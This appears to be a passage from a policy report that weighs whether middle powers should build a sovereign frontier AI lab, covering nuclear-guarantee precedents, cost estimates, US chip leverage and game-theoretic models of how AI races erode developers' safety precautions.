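These cases are a small and unusual sample. Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combine a statistical analysis of many cases with a study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They find that security guarantees "significantly reduce" recipients' tendency to seek nuclear weapons. Baillie (2018) offers a possible explanation: a guarantee can substitute for nuclear weapons if the ally believes its patron has the capability, interest and resolve to honour it.

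A statistically significant effect need not be large. Even with American guarantees, 12 of 27 clients, or 44 per cent, explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War, according to a count by Gerzhoy that Miller cites. To know how much the guarantees achieved, we would have to know how many of the 27 would have done so without them. If 70 per cent would have, the guarantees cut the rate by more than a third, but if 50 per cent would have, they cut it by only a ninth.

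Comparing these countries with ones that had no guarantee doesn't show which figure is right. By Lanoszka's count, at most about eleven of the thirty or so states that considered the bomb were outside both superpowers' alliances. By the end of the Cold War there were more than a hundred countries outside those alliances, so the rate among them was about one in ten. The rate among countries under American protection was four times as high, more likely because Washington protected countries such as West Germany and South Korea, which had dangerous neighbours and enough industry to build a bomb, than because protection made countries want one. Statisticians can adjust for threats and wealth, but not for everything that led Washington to protect one country and not another.

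Researchers can avoid this selection problem by asking the same people about different situations. Between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 foreign-policy officials and experts in sixteen European NATO countries rated their support for acquiring nuclear weapons on a five-point scale. The average was 1.9. It rose to 2.35 when they imagined the United States abandoning their country, and to 2.18 when they imagined the United States threatening to do so unless their country spent more on defence. Nearly half said the American alliance was the main reason their government was not seeking nuclear weapons. People may behave differently in a real crisis, but these answers suggest that security guarantees reduce support for acquiring nuclear weapons, and that most allies would not build a bomb as soon as they lost their guarantee.

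Monteiro and Debs argue in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) that only very powerful states, and weak states without ironclad guarantees, decide they need nuclear weapons. Miller objects that this cannot explain West Germany, which had about as strong a guarantee as any ally has ever received. Gerzhoy's explanation is that an ally in danger always worries about what its patron will do later. This is the commitment problem again, and it did not require the patron to become much stronger.

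### Ukraine's assurances

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads from the Soviet Union, although Moscow controlled their launch codes. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to attack it. Ukraine sent the last of the warheads to Russia in 1996.

The memorandum offers "assurances" and does not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. The signatories agreed to consult if questions arose about their commitments, and to seek UN Security Council action only if an aggressor used or threatened to use nuclear weapons. Russia has a veto on the Council. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The United States and Britain later sent weapons, which the memorandum did not require.

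Keeping the warheads might not have saved Ukraine, because it would have had to gain control of them and then maintain them against the wishes of Washington and Moscow. But Ukraine traded something it could not easily get back for promises that Russia could break at any time. A government that closed a national AI lab in return for access to American models would make a similar trade. The staff would leave, the chips would become obsolete, and the lab would take years to rebuild if Washington withdrew access.

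### Which lessons carry over to AI

Britain and France protected themselves with forces far smaller than the Soviet Union's. By the early 1970s Britain could count on having only one submarine at sea at a time, but its sixteen missiles were enough to threaten Moscow. As Fearon argues, protection depends on whether some weapons would survive an attack.

A second-rate AI lab may give a country much less protection than a second-rate nuclear arsenal. Suppose an attacker's model finds 100 serious flaws in a power grid's software, and the defender's model finds and repairs 80 of them. The attacker still has 20 ways in and needs only one. The weaker model would be good enough if it could eventually find every flaw that mattered, or if the country had another deterrent, such as nuclear weapons or a credible threat to sabotage the attacker's data centres.

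An AI lab would also lose its value faster than a nuclear weapons program. Britain took five years to match the American hydrogen bomb, and its work still interested American designers. An AI lab five years behind would have nothing to offer the leader. A country could repeat Britain's success only if its lab stayed within perhaps a year of the frontier, and it would have to keep paying to stay that close for as long as the race lasted.

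AI is much easier to copy than a bomb. A spy who stole a bomb design still needed plutonium and factories, but someone who steals a model needs only chips to run it. The leading AI power therefore has even more reason to keep its best technology at home than the United States had in 1946. But it can let allies use a model over the internet without giving them a copy. The closest nuclear equivalent was the Thor missile, which British crews operated from British soil while the Americans kept custody of the warheads. This kind of sharing is easier for a patron to accept and to stop.

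Allies will also find it harder to judge whether an AI guarantee is sincere. Lanoszka finds that allies trust American troops on their territory more than American promises, or even American nuclear weapons stationed there. Troops take time to withdraw, and an attack on the ally would probably kill some of them. A data centre on allied soil is the nearest equivalent in an AI pact, but a poor one, because an American company could stop supplying it with new models without moving any people or equipment.

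Private ownership of AI labs helps US allies, at least for now, because AI companies want foreign customers and will lobby to keep them. Hydrogen bombs had no such commercial market. Britain waited twelve years for nuclear cooperation to resume, while most foreign users of Fable 5 waited 18 days. If Washington took over the labs or reserved their best models for its own use, allies would be in a position much more like Britain's in 1946. Leicht advises allies to remember how hard it was to get the United States to share nuclear weapons, and notes that some American policy writers now question sharing AI even within the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

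The lesson about promises holds despite these differences because it comes from American politics. A secret agreement with one president did not bind the next president or Congress, and Truman interpreted "full and effective cooperation" as narrowly as possible. An ally should therefore want a published agreement that Congress has approved and that specifies which models it covers. A future administration could still break such an agreement, but would find it harder to misplace or reinterpret.

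The nuclear record also gives little reason to expect that allied labs would prevent one power's dominance. The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly in 1949, three years before Britain tested its first bomb. Britain and France gained security and influence from their bombs, but the two superpowers continued to dominate.

Whether a country that builds anyway can sustain its programme depends largely on who supplies it. Washington could close Taiwan's reactor because it controlled the heavy water, and it could close a European AI lab in much the same way by cutting off American chips. France escaped this pressure because it could pay for its programme and sustain it without American technology. No middle power today makes AI chips that could replace Nvidia's at the scale a frontier lab needs.

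## What it would take to build a frontier lab elsewhere

A coalition of middle powers could build a frontier lab for about $500 billion over four years, according to an estimate Leicht published in June 2026, days after Washington barred foreigners from Fable 5. The members could afford this together. They would find it harder to buy three million American-designed chips for a project meant to end their dependence on America, and to catch up with companies that keep improving.

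### The inputs

Leicht assumes the lab would copy the methods of the leading American companies, since no other approach has produced a frontier model. The lab would need six inputs.

| Input | Amount | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell generation | Purchases over four years |
| Power | 5–6 gigawatts | Short where the grid has spare capacity, longer where it needs new power stations |
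| Data centres | Several large sites in different countries | 18–24 months for a big one |
| Researchers | 7 founders, about 150 senior researchers and 3,000 other staff | Work can start at once on rented chips |
| Data | Mostly public text, plus material that paid experts write or label | Continuous |
| Revenue | Enough to pay for each new generation of models | None for about two years |

Leicht bases the number of chips on what one major American lab has already scheduled. The new lab would have few customers to serve at first but more research to do. Reports of Chinese models that cost a few million dollars greatly understate the cost of building such a lab, because they cover only the final training run. A lab also needs chips for earlier experiments, further training after that run and the AI agents that write its code. Abecassis and colleagues put the combined compute of the G7 members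 other than the United States at about 79,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip, in October 2025. Even if a Blackwell chip were no faster than an H100, the new lab would need 38 times that much compute.

Middle powers are better placed to supply electricity. Chatham House thinks energy could be the main bottleneck for AI by 2030, even in the United States. Leicht would put data centres in places with power to spare, such as Australia, Scandinavia, France and the old industrial areas of Germany. Scattered sites make training harder, because the chips in a single run constantly exchange results. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* finds that distributed training, which links several sites for one run, would substantially ease Europe's problems with power and political coordination, though it would not give Europe more chips.

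Abecassis and colleagues are optimistic about hiring because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who moved to American companies long ago, and it is based on citations of published work, while frontier labs keep their best methods secret. Leicht proposes hiring mostly from those labs so that recruits bring the methods with them, which he calls "somewhat legal industrial espionage". He expects this to work less well as the labs share fewer secrets with their own staff.

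A new lab would need AI agents as well as human staff, since agents already do much of the work at American labs. The best agents are American, so the lab would have to rent them from its competitors until it had built its own. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier AI. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that another company might sell access if that company didn't take the project seriously. Otherwise the lab could start with Chinese open-weight agents, which would slow it down.

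The lab would then need customers. American labs use the income from each model to help pay for the next. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had about 80 per cent of the world market for consumer chatbots in July 2025, while France's Mistral had less than 4 per cent of the French market. Leicht expects the coalition's governments to be the new lab's first customers, and thinks they may have to push their countries' companies to buy its models too.

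### The $500 billion estimate

Leicht gives a figure for each part of the project.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Measures to keep public support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented chips and government supercomputers until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Grid improvements and power stations | $10 billion |
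| Electricity | $3 billion |
| American coding agents for 18 months | $3 billion |
| **Total** | **$486–511 billion** |

Chips and data centres make up more than half of the total. The price includes a premium because the lab would be an inexperienced builder buying in a crowded market. The $80 billion is for what Leicht calls "a package of bribes", including cheaper electricity for industry, payments to regions that host data centres and compensation for people who lose out. Voters might otherwise turn against the project before it produced anything.

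Leicht claims only to have the right order of magnitude, and some of the smaller items look wrong. Paying 150 senior researchers $5–8 million a year each would take at most $4.8 billion over four years, but Leicht budgets $10 billion. The $3 billion for electricity would run 5.5 gigawatts for only about a year at $60 a megawatt-hour. The $25 billion for acquisitions was meant to buy about half of the middle powers' AI companies, but Mistral alone is now worth nearly that much. Correcting all three would probably change the total by less than a tenth.

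Abecassis and colleagues project much lower costs for 2028, at $6.6 billion for the leading training run and $20.6 billion for the leading cluster of chips. But a lab needs many runs and several years of chips. The projections also look too low. They project that building the leading cluster in 2026 will cost $5.7 billion, yet Leicht reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, just to rent xAI's Colossus cluster.

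The large American technology companies spend far more than Leicht's project would. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) puts the four companies' capital spending at about $410 billion in 2025 and a projected $725 billion in 2026. Leicht's project would cost $125 billion a year, 30 per cent of the first figure and 17 per cent of the second. The comparison somewhat overstates the companies' advantage, because much of their spending goes on serving billions of customers. But Meta has had plenty of money and chips and has still struggled to reach the frontier, which Abecassis and colleagues attribute partly to a shortage of leading researchers.

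The middle powers could borrow the money. Germany has taken on special debt packages of a similar size by itself, and a coalition would split the cost among its members. They would also own the lab and could sell shares in it if it succeeded.

### Catching a moving frontier

Suppose a European lab starts in December 2026 and takes three years to match the best American model available when it started. It will then be three years behind, unless American progress has stopped. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every year, the lab's models will manage tasks an eighth as long as the leader's. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR has measured, three years will bring ten doublings, and the lab's models will manage tasks about a thousandth as long. Nobody knows whether that pace will last, but the lab would be far behind either way.

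A fixed budget falls behind in the same way. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the cost of the leading training run grows 2.4 times a year. At that rate, their figure of about $1.15 billion for 2026 becomes almost $16 billion in 2029. A lab that had set aside $1.15 billion for its 2029 model could pay for only 7 per cent of the leader's run. Better chips and algorithms would let the lab do more with that money, but the leader would have them too.

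To catch up by the end of 2029, the lab would have to close its initial gap and match three years of new progress. If it started from an open-weight model four months behind the frontier, it would need to make 40 months of progress in 36, or move 11 per cent faster than the leader. If it started two years behind, it would have to move 67 per cent faster. Open-weight models therefore remove most of the initial gap, but the lab would still have to outpace companies with more chips, more revenue and better coding agents.

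Leicht is more hopeful, and thinks a well-run project might release a frontier model within about two years of starting. The lab would then have to release another, because such a model would help "for about three months".

### One country, several countries or a fast follower

The main advantage of a national lab is that it would have to satisfy only one government. Leicht doubts that any middle power could pay for one alone, and Abecassis and colleagues think building one would take something like a war economy. A country can also pay for a national champion and then lose it to a foreign buyer. The Finnish company Silo used public supercomputers in Finland and the EU before the American chipmaker AMD bought it in 2024.

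The Oxford *Blueprint*, by Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a partnership of several countries with a few core sites. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive licences to use the models. They would oversee the managers, who would make daily decisions. The partnership would spend part of its budget on methods that need less compute and on the reliability that hospitals and governments want. Leicht thinks new methods are too risky to be the main plan, because a company with more chips and researchers would probably find them first.

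Tan and colleagues propose a "Public AI Company" modelled on Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments set up to compete with Boeing. The partners would collaborate on pre-training, the first and most general stage of training. Each country would then adapt the shared model to its own language and run it in its own data centres. The company would start with two to four labs, and no country would have a permanent quota of the work. Ten people could build a first product from existing open models in three months, with about $150,000 of computing. The company would close if it failed to grow.

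Leicht instead wants the project to be as large as possible from the first day, with money that members cannot withdraw. He would set it up like a private frontier lab and have each government deal with it through a senior politician, whom he calls a "project czar". The EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely members. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they still hope for good terms from Washington.

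Starting small limits the partners' losses if they quarrel, but a small lab could easily fall further behind the frontier during the years it spends growing. Airbus had more time, because an airliner can stay on sale for decades. Its customers were also few and often state-owned, so governments could arrange the first orders. Tan and colleagues acknowledge both differences. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had its own balance sheet, a duty to deliver and binding orders, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had little capital and no product that anyone was responsible for. An AI partnership could copy what Airbus did right, but it could not slow its competitors.

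In the Taipei Times, Jacob Taylor and Joshua Tan offer a more recent precedent in Apertus, a Swiss open model. People around the world can use it because labs and cloud providers in countries including Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia have pooled their computers to run it. Running a finished model together is much easier than training one together, though, because each computer can answer a different user's question by itself.

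A fast follower would aim to stay a few months behind the leaders and publish its models. Leicht distinguishes two versions. One does all its own research but more slowly, so it costs almost as much as a frontier lab and never has the best product to sell. The other copies the leaders, partly by distilling their models. It is cheaper but can work only while the leaders let outsiders use their best models.

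Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht for 80,000 Hours, suggested that Washington might welcome an allied follower because the best open-weight model would then no longer be Chinese. Leicht replied that a follower four months behind would give terrorists and hostile states every dangerous American capability after that delay. American companies would also have only four months to earn money from a model before a free one undercut it. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to push against releasing open-weight models once they become dangerous enough. A European follower would presumably face the same pressure from its own governments, so its plan to publish its models might fail just when they became valuable.

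### How far existing efforts have got

No middle power has a lab at the frontier. Mistral is probably the best-known attempt to build one. It has raised €3 billion (about $3.5 billion) at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Samsung led the round in September, and the Scaleup Europe Fund took part (Kitson, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a valuation of €21bn*). The €3 billion would cover less than three months of Anthropic's rent for Colossus. Brookings notes that Mistral now also hosts other companies' models and sells computing capacity, and relies increasingly on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers.

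Cohere, a Canadian company, has less money. Goldman (2026), in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*, reports that Cohere partnered with the German company Aleph Alpha in April 2026. Schwarz Group, a large shareholder in Aleph Alpha, promised $600 million. Goldman says that Cohere has struggled to keep up with the American leaders, and Leicht judges that neither Cohere nor Mistral has come close to them.

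South Korea has achieved more with its money than most countries. Its government supports several groups of companies that compete to build national models. According to the science ministry, Epoch AI added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models. In 2025 South Korea produced eight such models, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. A model can be notable without being near the frontier, and Brookings does not consider the Korean models equal to the best American or Chinese systems.

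Japan's Noetra has 44 investors and is aimed at robots and factories. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, less than 1 per cent of the number in Leicht's project. Its first major model is due around fiscal year 2028, and a model designed for robots is due around 2030.

The European Union is spending mainly on computing. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", very large AI data centres. The EU and national governments will provide up to €10 billion and hope to attract at least €20 billion of private money. The Commission had announced €20 billion for the gigafactories in February 2025, so Brookings concludes that the public commitment has shrunk. Abecassis and colleagues expected five sites with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, but the first sites are now unlikely to open before mid-2028.

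If each of the seven had 100,000 chips, Europe would have 700,000, less than a quarter of what Leicht thinks one frontier lab needs. The sites would also be in different countries and serve many users. Unless distributed training could combine them, each would probably be too small for frontier work.

### American chips and American retaliation

The United States could stop most of these projects by restricting chip exports. Leicht thinks it would probably try, because a government that denies foreigners access to Fable 5 has little reason to let them buy the chips to build their own. Washington has been reluctant to cut off China completely, partly because it fears that Chinese companies would learn to make better chips. It has less reason to fear this from Europe, which Leicht thinks could not make its own chips within five years.

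Washington could also retaliate outside AI by raising tariffs, sharing less intelligence or reducing its help to Ukraine. Brookings adds that Washington could attach conditions to licences for advanced chips and to cloud contracts. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that had signed the June statement on AI. The draft says members of Pax Silica cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Its immediate target is China's new AI organisation, but it never names China, and Brookings points out that the wording could cover an independent project by allies. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent.

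Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten the American supply chain in return. If the United States stopped selling it chips, the coalition would withhold ASML's machines, raw materials and, if Japan and South Korea had joined, memory chips. The threat would also be aimed at Nvidia, which wants more customers and has influence in Washington. The demand would be small, since the Americans would only have to keep selling chips. But a coalition that used its chokepoints to protect the lab could not also use them to bargain for access to American models.

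guywj, in a reply to Leicht, doubts that such threats have worked so far. ASML's monopoly has brought the Netherlands more American pressure and almost no leverage, because the United States can hit back through security, finance and trade. guywj would therefore try joint bargaining for access first, and have the same coalition build a lab only if that failed. The drawback is that Washington would have warning, and could restrict chips before the coalition had ordered any.

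Leicht also hopes that Americans would dismiss the project until it had its chips, by which time it would be too late to stop. This is only partly right, because Washington could wait until the lab looked like a serious rival, then end deliveries and still push it well behind. If the lab had as much compute as the leader when deliveries ended, it would have 53 per cent as much a year later and 28 per cent after two years, assuming the leader's clusters kept growing 1.9 times a year, the rate that Abecassis and colleagues use for spending on them.

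Brookings suggests that the middle powers buy chips together, keep some in reserve and support Asian manufacturers such as Samsung and Japan's Rapidus. It accepts that none of this would close the gap at the frontier. Reserves would at least let hospitals and power grids keep using existing models during a cut-off.

### Whether a lab behind the frontier is worth having

Leicht argues that a sovereign lab that fails to reach the frontier would not solve the problem it was built for. If the United States withholds its best models and these decide economic and military strength, a model several months behind gives no protection, and the follower will struggle to copy models it can't see. If the United States doesn't withhold them, a country can buy them and save its money.

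This is a strong argument against spending hundreds of billions on second place, but it leaves out a temporary or partial cut-off like the one in June 2026. A government can't know whether its access will last, so a weaker model that it controls would be useful insurance. Leicht accepts this in *Import Imperatives* and suggests that European allies might keep a company such as Mistral as a joint fallback, though only with limited support that doesn't interfere with imports.

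A European follower would be worth less as insurance than it seems, because Chinese open-weight models already provide some of the same protection for free. It would add models that defence ministries could trust more, and some assurance of getting new models if China stopped publishing its own. These benefits could justify spending a few billion euros, but it would be hard to justify Leicht's whole budget with them.

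Abecassis and colleagues argue that a partnership to build a lab could also strengthen its members' bargaining position, even if the lab never took the lead. As with Britain's hydrogen bomb, that would depend on staying close enough to the leader to have something to offer. Having Mistral did not keep France from losing access to Fable 5 at the same time as everyone else.

Abecassis and colleagues also say that the investment is "not all-or-nothing", because even a failed partnership would bring home researchers, collect good data and build useful data centres. Leicht sees a danger in such partial success. A government whose lab reports steady progress may put off other arrangements until it is too late, and may then force its companies to use the lab's inferior models to justify the expense. Tan and colleagues' plan to close a company that fails to grow would reduce this risk if politicians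 were willing to carry it out.

An older model is good enough for many purposes. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* recommends that Britain and Canada concentrate on narrower uses, such as farm work, shipbuilding and health care. A fallback lab could serve these uses well, but not cyber defence against attackers with better models. It would therefore do more to protect the economy than to protect the state, although the main reason to build one is fear for the state's independence.

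### Adopting AI instead of building it

Leicht does not expect anyone to build the lab, and he does not recommend building it for now. In *The Race Worth Winning*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, Leicht and Dean Ball argue that middle powers can still compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. These countries would need contracts that guarantee access, public services that can change quickly, and a profitable position in the supply chain. They would also need a way to support citizens if income moved from wages to profits and from their economies to the countries that build AI.

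Imports carry three risks, which Leicht says need different remedies. A supplier may raise its prices, but a customer that can easily switch models is fairly safe from that. A supplier short of chips may ration access, so a country should buy from several companies and have data centres of its own. The supplier's government may also cut the country off altogether. Leicht admits nothing removes this risk, though secure local data centres and a fallback model would limit the damage.

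Adoption is cheaper than building and pays off even if superintelligence never arrives. It does nothing, however, to stop one power from becoming dominant.

Brookings proposes a middle course that relies on government purchasing. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services. If they reserved 1 per cent of that for AI from the middle powers, suppliers would have €20 billion a year in orders, twice the public money on offer for the gigafactories. Companies could borrow against these orders, as Airbus did, and governments would not need a new tax. Europe, Japan and South Korea would open their tenders to one another's companies. Brookings would start with fields such as telecommunications, defence and robotics, where buyers care who controls a system as well as what it costs.

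World trade rules limit such preferences but make exceptions for security. Guaranteed orders can also keep a bad product on the market, as Leicht fears, so the plan makes most sense where middle powers already have good products, such as factory robots. The plan would not pay for a frontier lab. Brookings estimates that even a programme confined to robots and industry would need several hundred billion dollars, while the public funds now available are in the tens of billions.

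Leicht told 80,000 Hours that he would support the full project if Washington blocked deals for access to its models and if governments really wanted to build. But he thinks a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the price, as chips became scarcer and American labs pulled further ahead. If the price rose by a fifth every six months, a coalition that spent two years testing whether Washington would keep its promises would have to pay about $1 trillion.

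## Whether another developer makes an accident more likely

A coalition that built its own frontier lab would add a competitor to the AI race, and competitors give each other reasons to be careless. A company that spends three months testing a model for dangerous behaviour can lose its lead to a rival that skips the tests. But several developers may be safer than one, because they can check each other's work and no single mistake would decide the outcome.

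Most of the theory comes from game-theoretic models, some simple enough to check by hand. The models show what makes a race dangerous and when one more lab would matter, but their percentages aren't forecasts.

### How a rival wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Choosing complete safety over no precautions therefore lowers a team's score as much as losing one unit of capability would.

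Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up could win by choosing a level just under 0.4, for an expected payoff of about 0.4. Letting the leader win would give the runner-up only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it would choose the lower safety level, and the leader would have to drop some precautions to stay in front. This continues until the leader's safety level falls to 0.4. The runner-up would then have to go just below 0.2 to win, which gains it nothing because it can expect 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by letting the leader win.

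In general, with a lead of Δ, the runner-up is indifferent when s − Δ = s(1 − e), where s is the leader's safety and e is the enmity. Solving for s gives Δ/e, the formula Armstrong and colleagues use for the leader's safety, with a maximum of 1. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2, the risk is 60 per cent at an enmity of 0.5 and 80 per cent at an enmity of 1.

| Leader's lead | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
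|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

The risks are this high partly because the model assumes that a team with no precautions always causes a disaster, and that the teams can't agree to slow down. The direction of the effects is more believable than the size of the risks. The leading team takes more precautions when it is far ahead and fewer when the runner-up is hostile.

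### Where a new lab would enter the race

Armstrong and colleagues also examine how the number of teams affects the risk. Suppose each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1. With n teams, these numbers divide the range into n + 1 gaps with an average length of 1/(n + 1), and the leader's lead is one of these gaps. The average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. At an enmity of 1, the average risk therefore rises from 67 per cent with two teams to 83 per cent with five.

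If enmity is only 0.5, the paper's formula gives a 42 per cent chance of an accident with two teams and 67 per cent with five. The risk from five moderately hostile teams is about the same as from two bitter enemies.

These are averages over random entrants, whereas a European lab would enter at a particular level. Suppose the leader is at 0.6, the runner-up is at 0.4 and enmity is 1, so the risk is 80 per cent. A new lab at 0.2 doesn't change the risk, because the runner-up is still the leader's closest rival. A lab at 0.5 halves the lead and raises the risk to 90 per cent. If the new lab somehow reached 0.9, it would lead by 0.3 and the risk would fall to 70 per cent. A middle-power lab would probably stay well behind the runner-up and so leave the risk unchanged.

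It also matters whether states or companies are racing. The leading American lab's closest rivals are other American labs, so a European lab a year behind would hardly affect the leader's decisions. If the US government took over the American labs and ran them as one project, the project's closest rival would be China, about six months behind.

The model gives every pair of teams the same enmity, but this assumption is easy to relax. If enmity varies, the leader has to deter each rival separately, so its safety is the lowest value of Δ/e among them. A Chinese lab that is 0.2 behind with an enmity of 1 limits the leader's safety to 0.2. An allied lab only 0.1 behind, but with an enmity of 0.25, would allow a safety of 0.4, so it adds no danger even though it is closer. A friendly competitor can therefore get much closer to the leader than a hostile one without adding danger. However, a country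 that spends $500 billion on a lab because it fears American dominance may be less friendly than its treaties suggest.

A security pact can change both the lead and enmity. Allied chips and researchers could lengthen the American lead over China and give American labs more time for precautions. But Beijing might then expect worse treatment if the United States won. If the lead grew from 0.2 to 0.3 while China's enmity rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the risk would stay at 60 per cent. The pact would also reduce enmity between Washington and its allies, but this helps only if an ally would otherwise be a close competitor.

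Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. But merging labs concentrates power, a drawback Forethought weighs in its study of a single Western project.

### What the racers know about each other

Knowing more about the teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations, in which the teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. The table applies their formulas to two teams. The range is the highest capability a team can have, divided by the capability it would give up to be completely safe, so a wide range means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

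| Enmity and range | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, range 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 1, range 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, range 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, range 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead doesn't know whether cutting corners would help. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If all teams know each other's capabilities, strong teams also take risks whenever a rival is close.

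The third row is an exception. When enmity is low and skill matters little, full knowledge is safer than private knowledge. The rule about numbers also has an exception. If teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot, more teams make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled. At an enmity of 0.5 and a range of 5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

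The AI race is probably closest to the last column. Companies sell their AI systems, and outside testers publish comparisons within weeks, although unreleased systems remain secret. Taken literally, the model is an argument against publishing these comparisons when rivals are close and hostile, but it leaves out their main benefit, which is that testers may find the flaw that would have caused the accident.

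### Luck, and accidents by the losers

In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its model uses a number m for how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably a better score leads to victory. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 55 per cent of the time at m = 2 and 73 per cent at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's.

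More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more from each precaution it drops. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could predict fairly well how long the work would take. They spent heavily on it and went ahead with the first test in 1945, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

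On this view, AI becomes more dangerous as its progress becomes more predictable. If a government believes that a given number of chips will produce a given capability, it can see how far a delay for testing would set it back. The plan to build a lab by copying known methods with three million chips relies on this predictability.

Luck also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities adds risk. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. In less decisive races, public knowledge helps because states that are far behind find out and stop competing. Without it, states can race on false beliefs, as in the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the United States, believing it was behind, rushed to build its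 own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

In Armstrong's model, a lab far behind is harmless because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. A real lab could lose control of a model during training, or let criminals steal one, without coming close to winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore count the loser's precautions too, which is their most important change for middle powers. This makes the race more dangerous, because the loser tends to be less careful and each state has less reason to be careful when part of the danger depends on its rival. If both states' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, each chooses 55 per cent as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered.

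A national lab a year behind the frontier still adds risk if its models are capable of causing a catastrophe, because each additional lab is another place where a catastrophe could start. It adds less risk if anyone can already download an equally capable open-weight model.

### Laggards that are good enough to gamble

A race can be more dangerous when one state is moderately behind than when the two are level. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a risky technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker one that it understands better. A state that is far behind gives up. A state that has drawn level can deploy a version it understands well and still hope to win. The danger comes from a state in between, which can win only by deploying a version it barely understands.

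This result, that the risk falls if the laggard catches up, holds only when enmity is high and older technology still gives the laggard a decent chance of winning. Otherwise, the laggard holds back until it has caught up, and a close race is more dangerous, as in Armstrong's model.

Partial success might be the worst result for a coalition of middle powers. A lab that never got near the frontier would have little reason to take risks, and one that reached it could take the time to be careful. A lab that had spent $300 billion, was six months behind and faced a vote on its next budget would be under great pressure to release whatever it had.

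In Stafford and colleagues' model, either helping the laggard catch up or helping the leader pull away could reduce the risk, but the researchers think outsiders may do better to reduce enmity or persuade both sides not to deploy the technology. With three racers, they find that two leaders and one laggard can be the safest arrangement when enmity and the performance of older technology are both moderate. But they suspect that more competitors would increase the risk in a world without secrets, because each would have less hope of winning safely.

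In their model, safety research could also make a disaster more likely. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful versions if each attempt has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Between 17 and 20 per cent the laggard holds back, and above 20 per cent the leader does too. Cutting the danger from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore lead both states to deploy and could increase the overall risk. Further improvements reduce that risk, because both states are already deploying.

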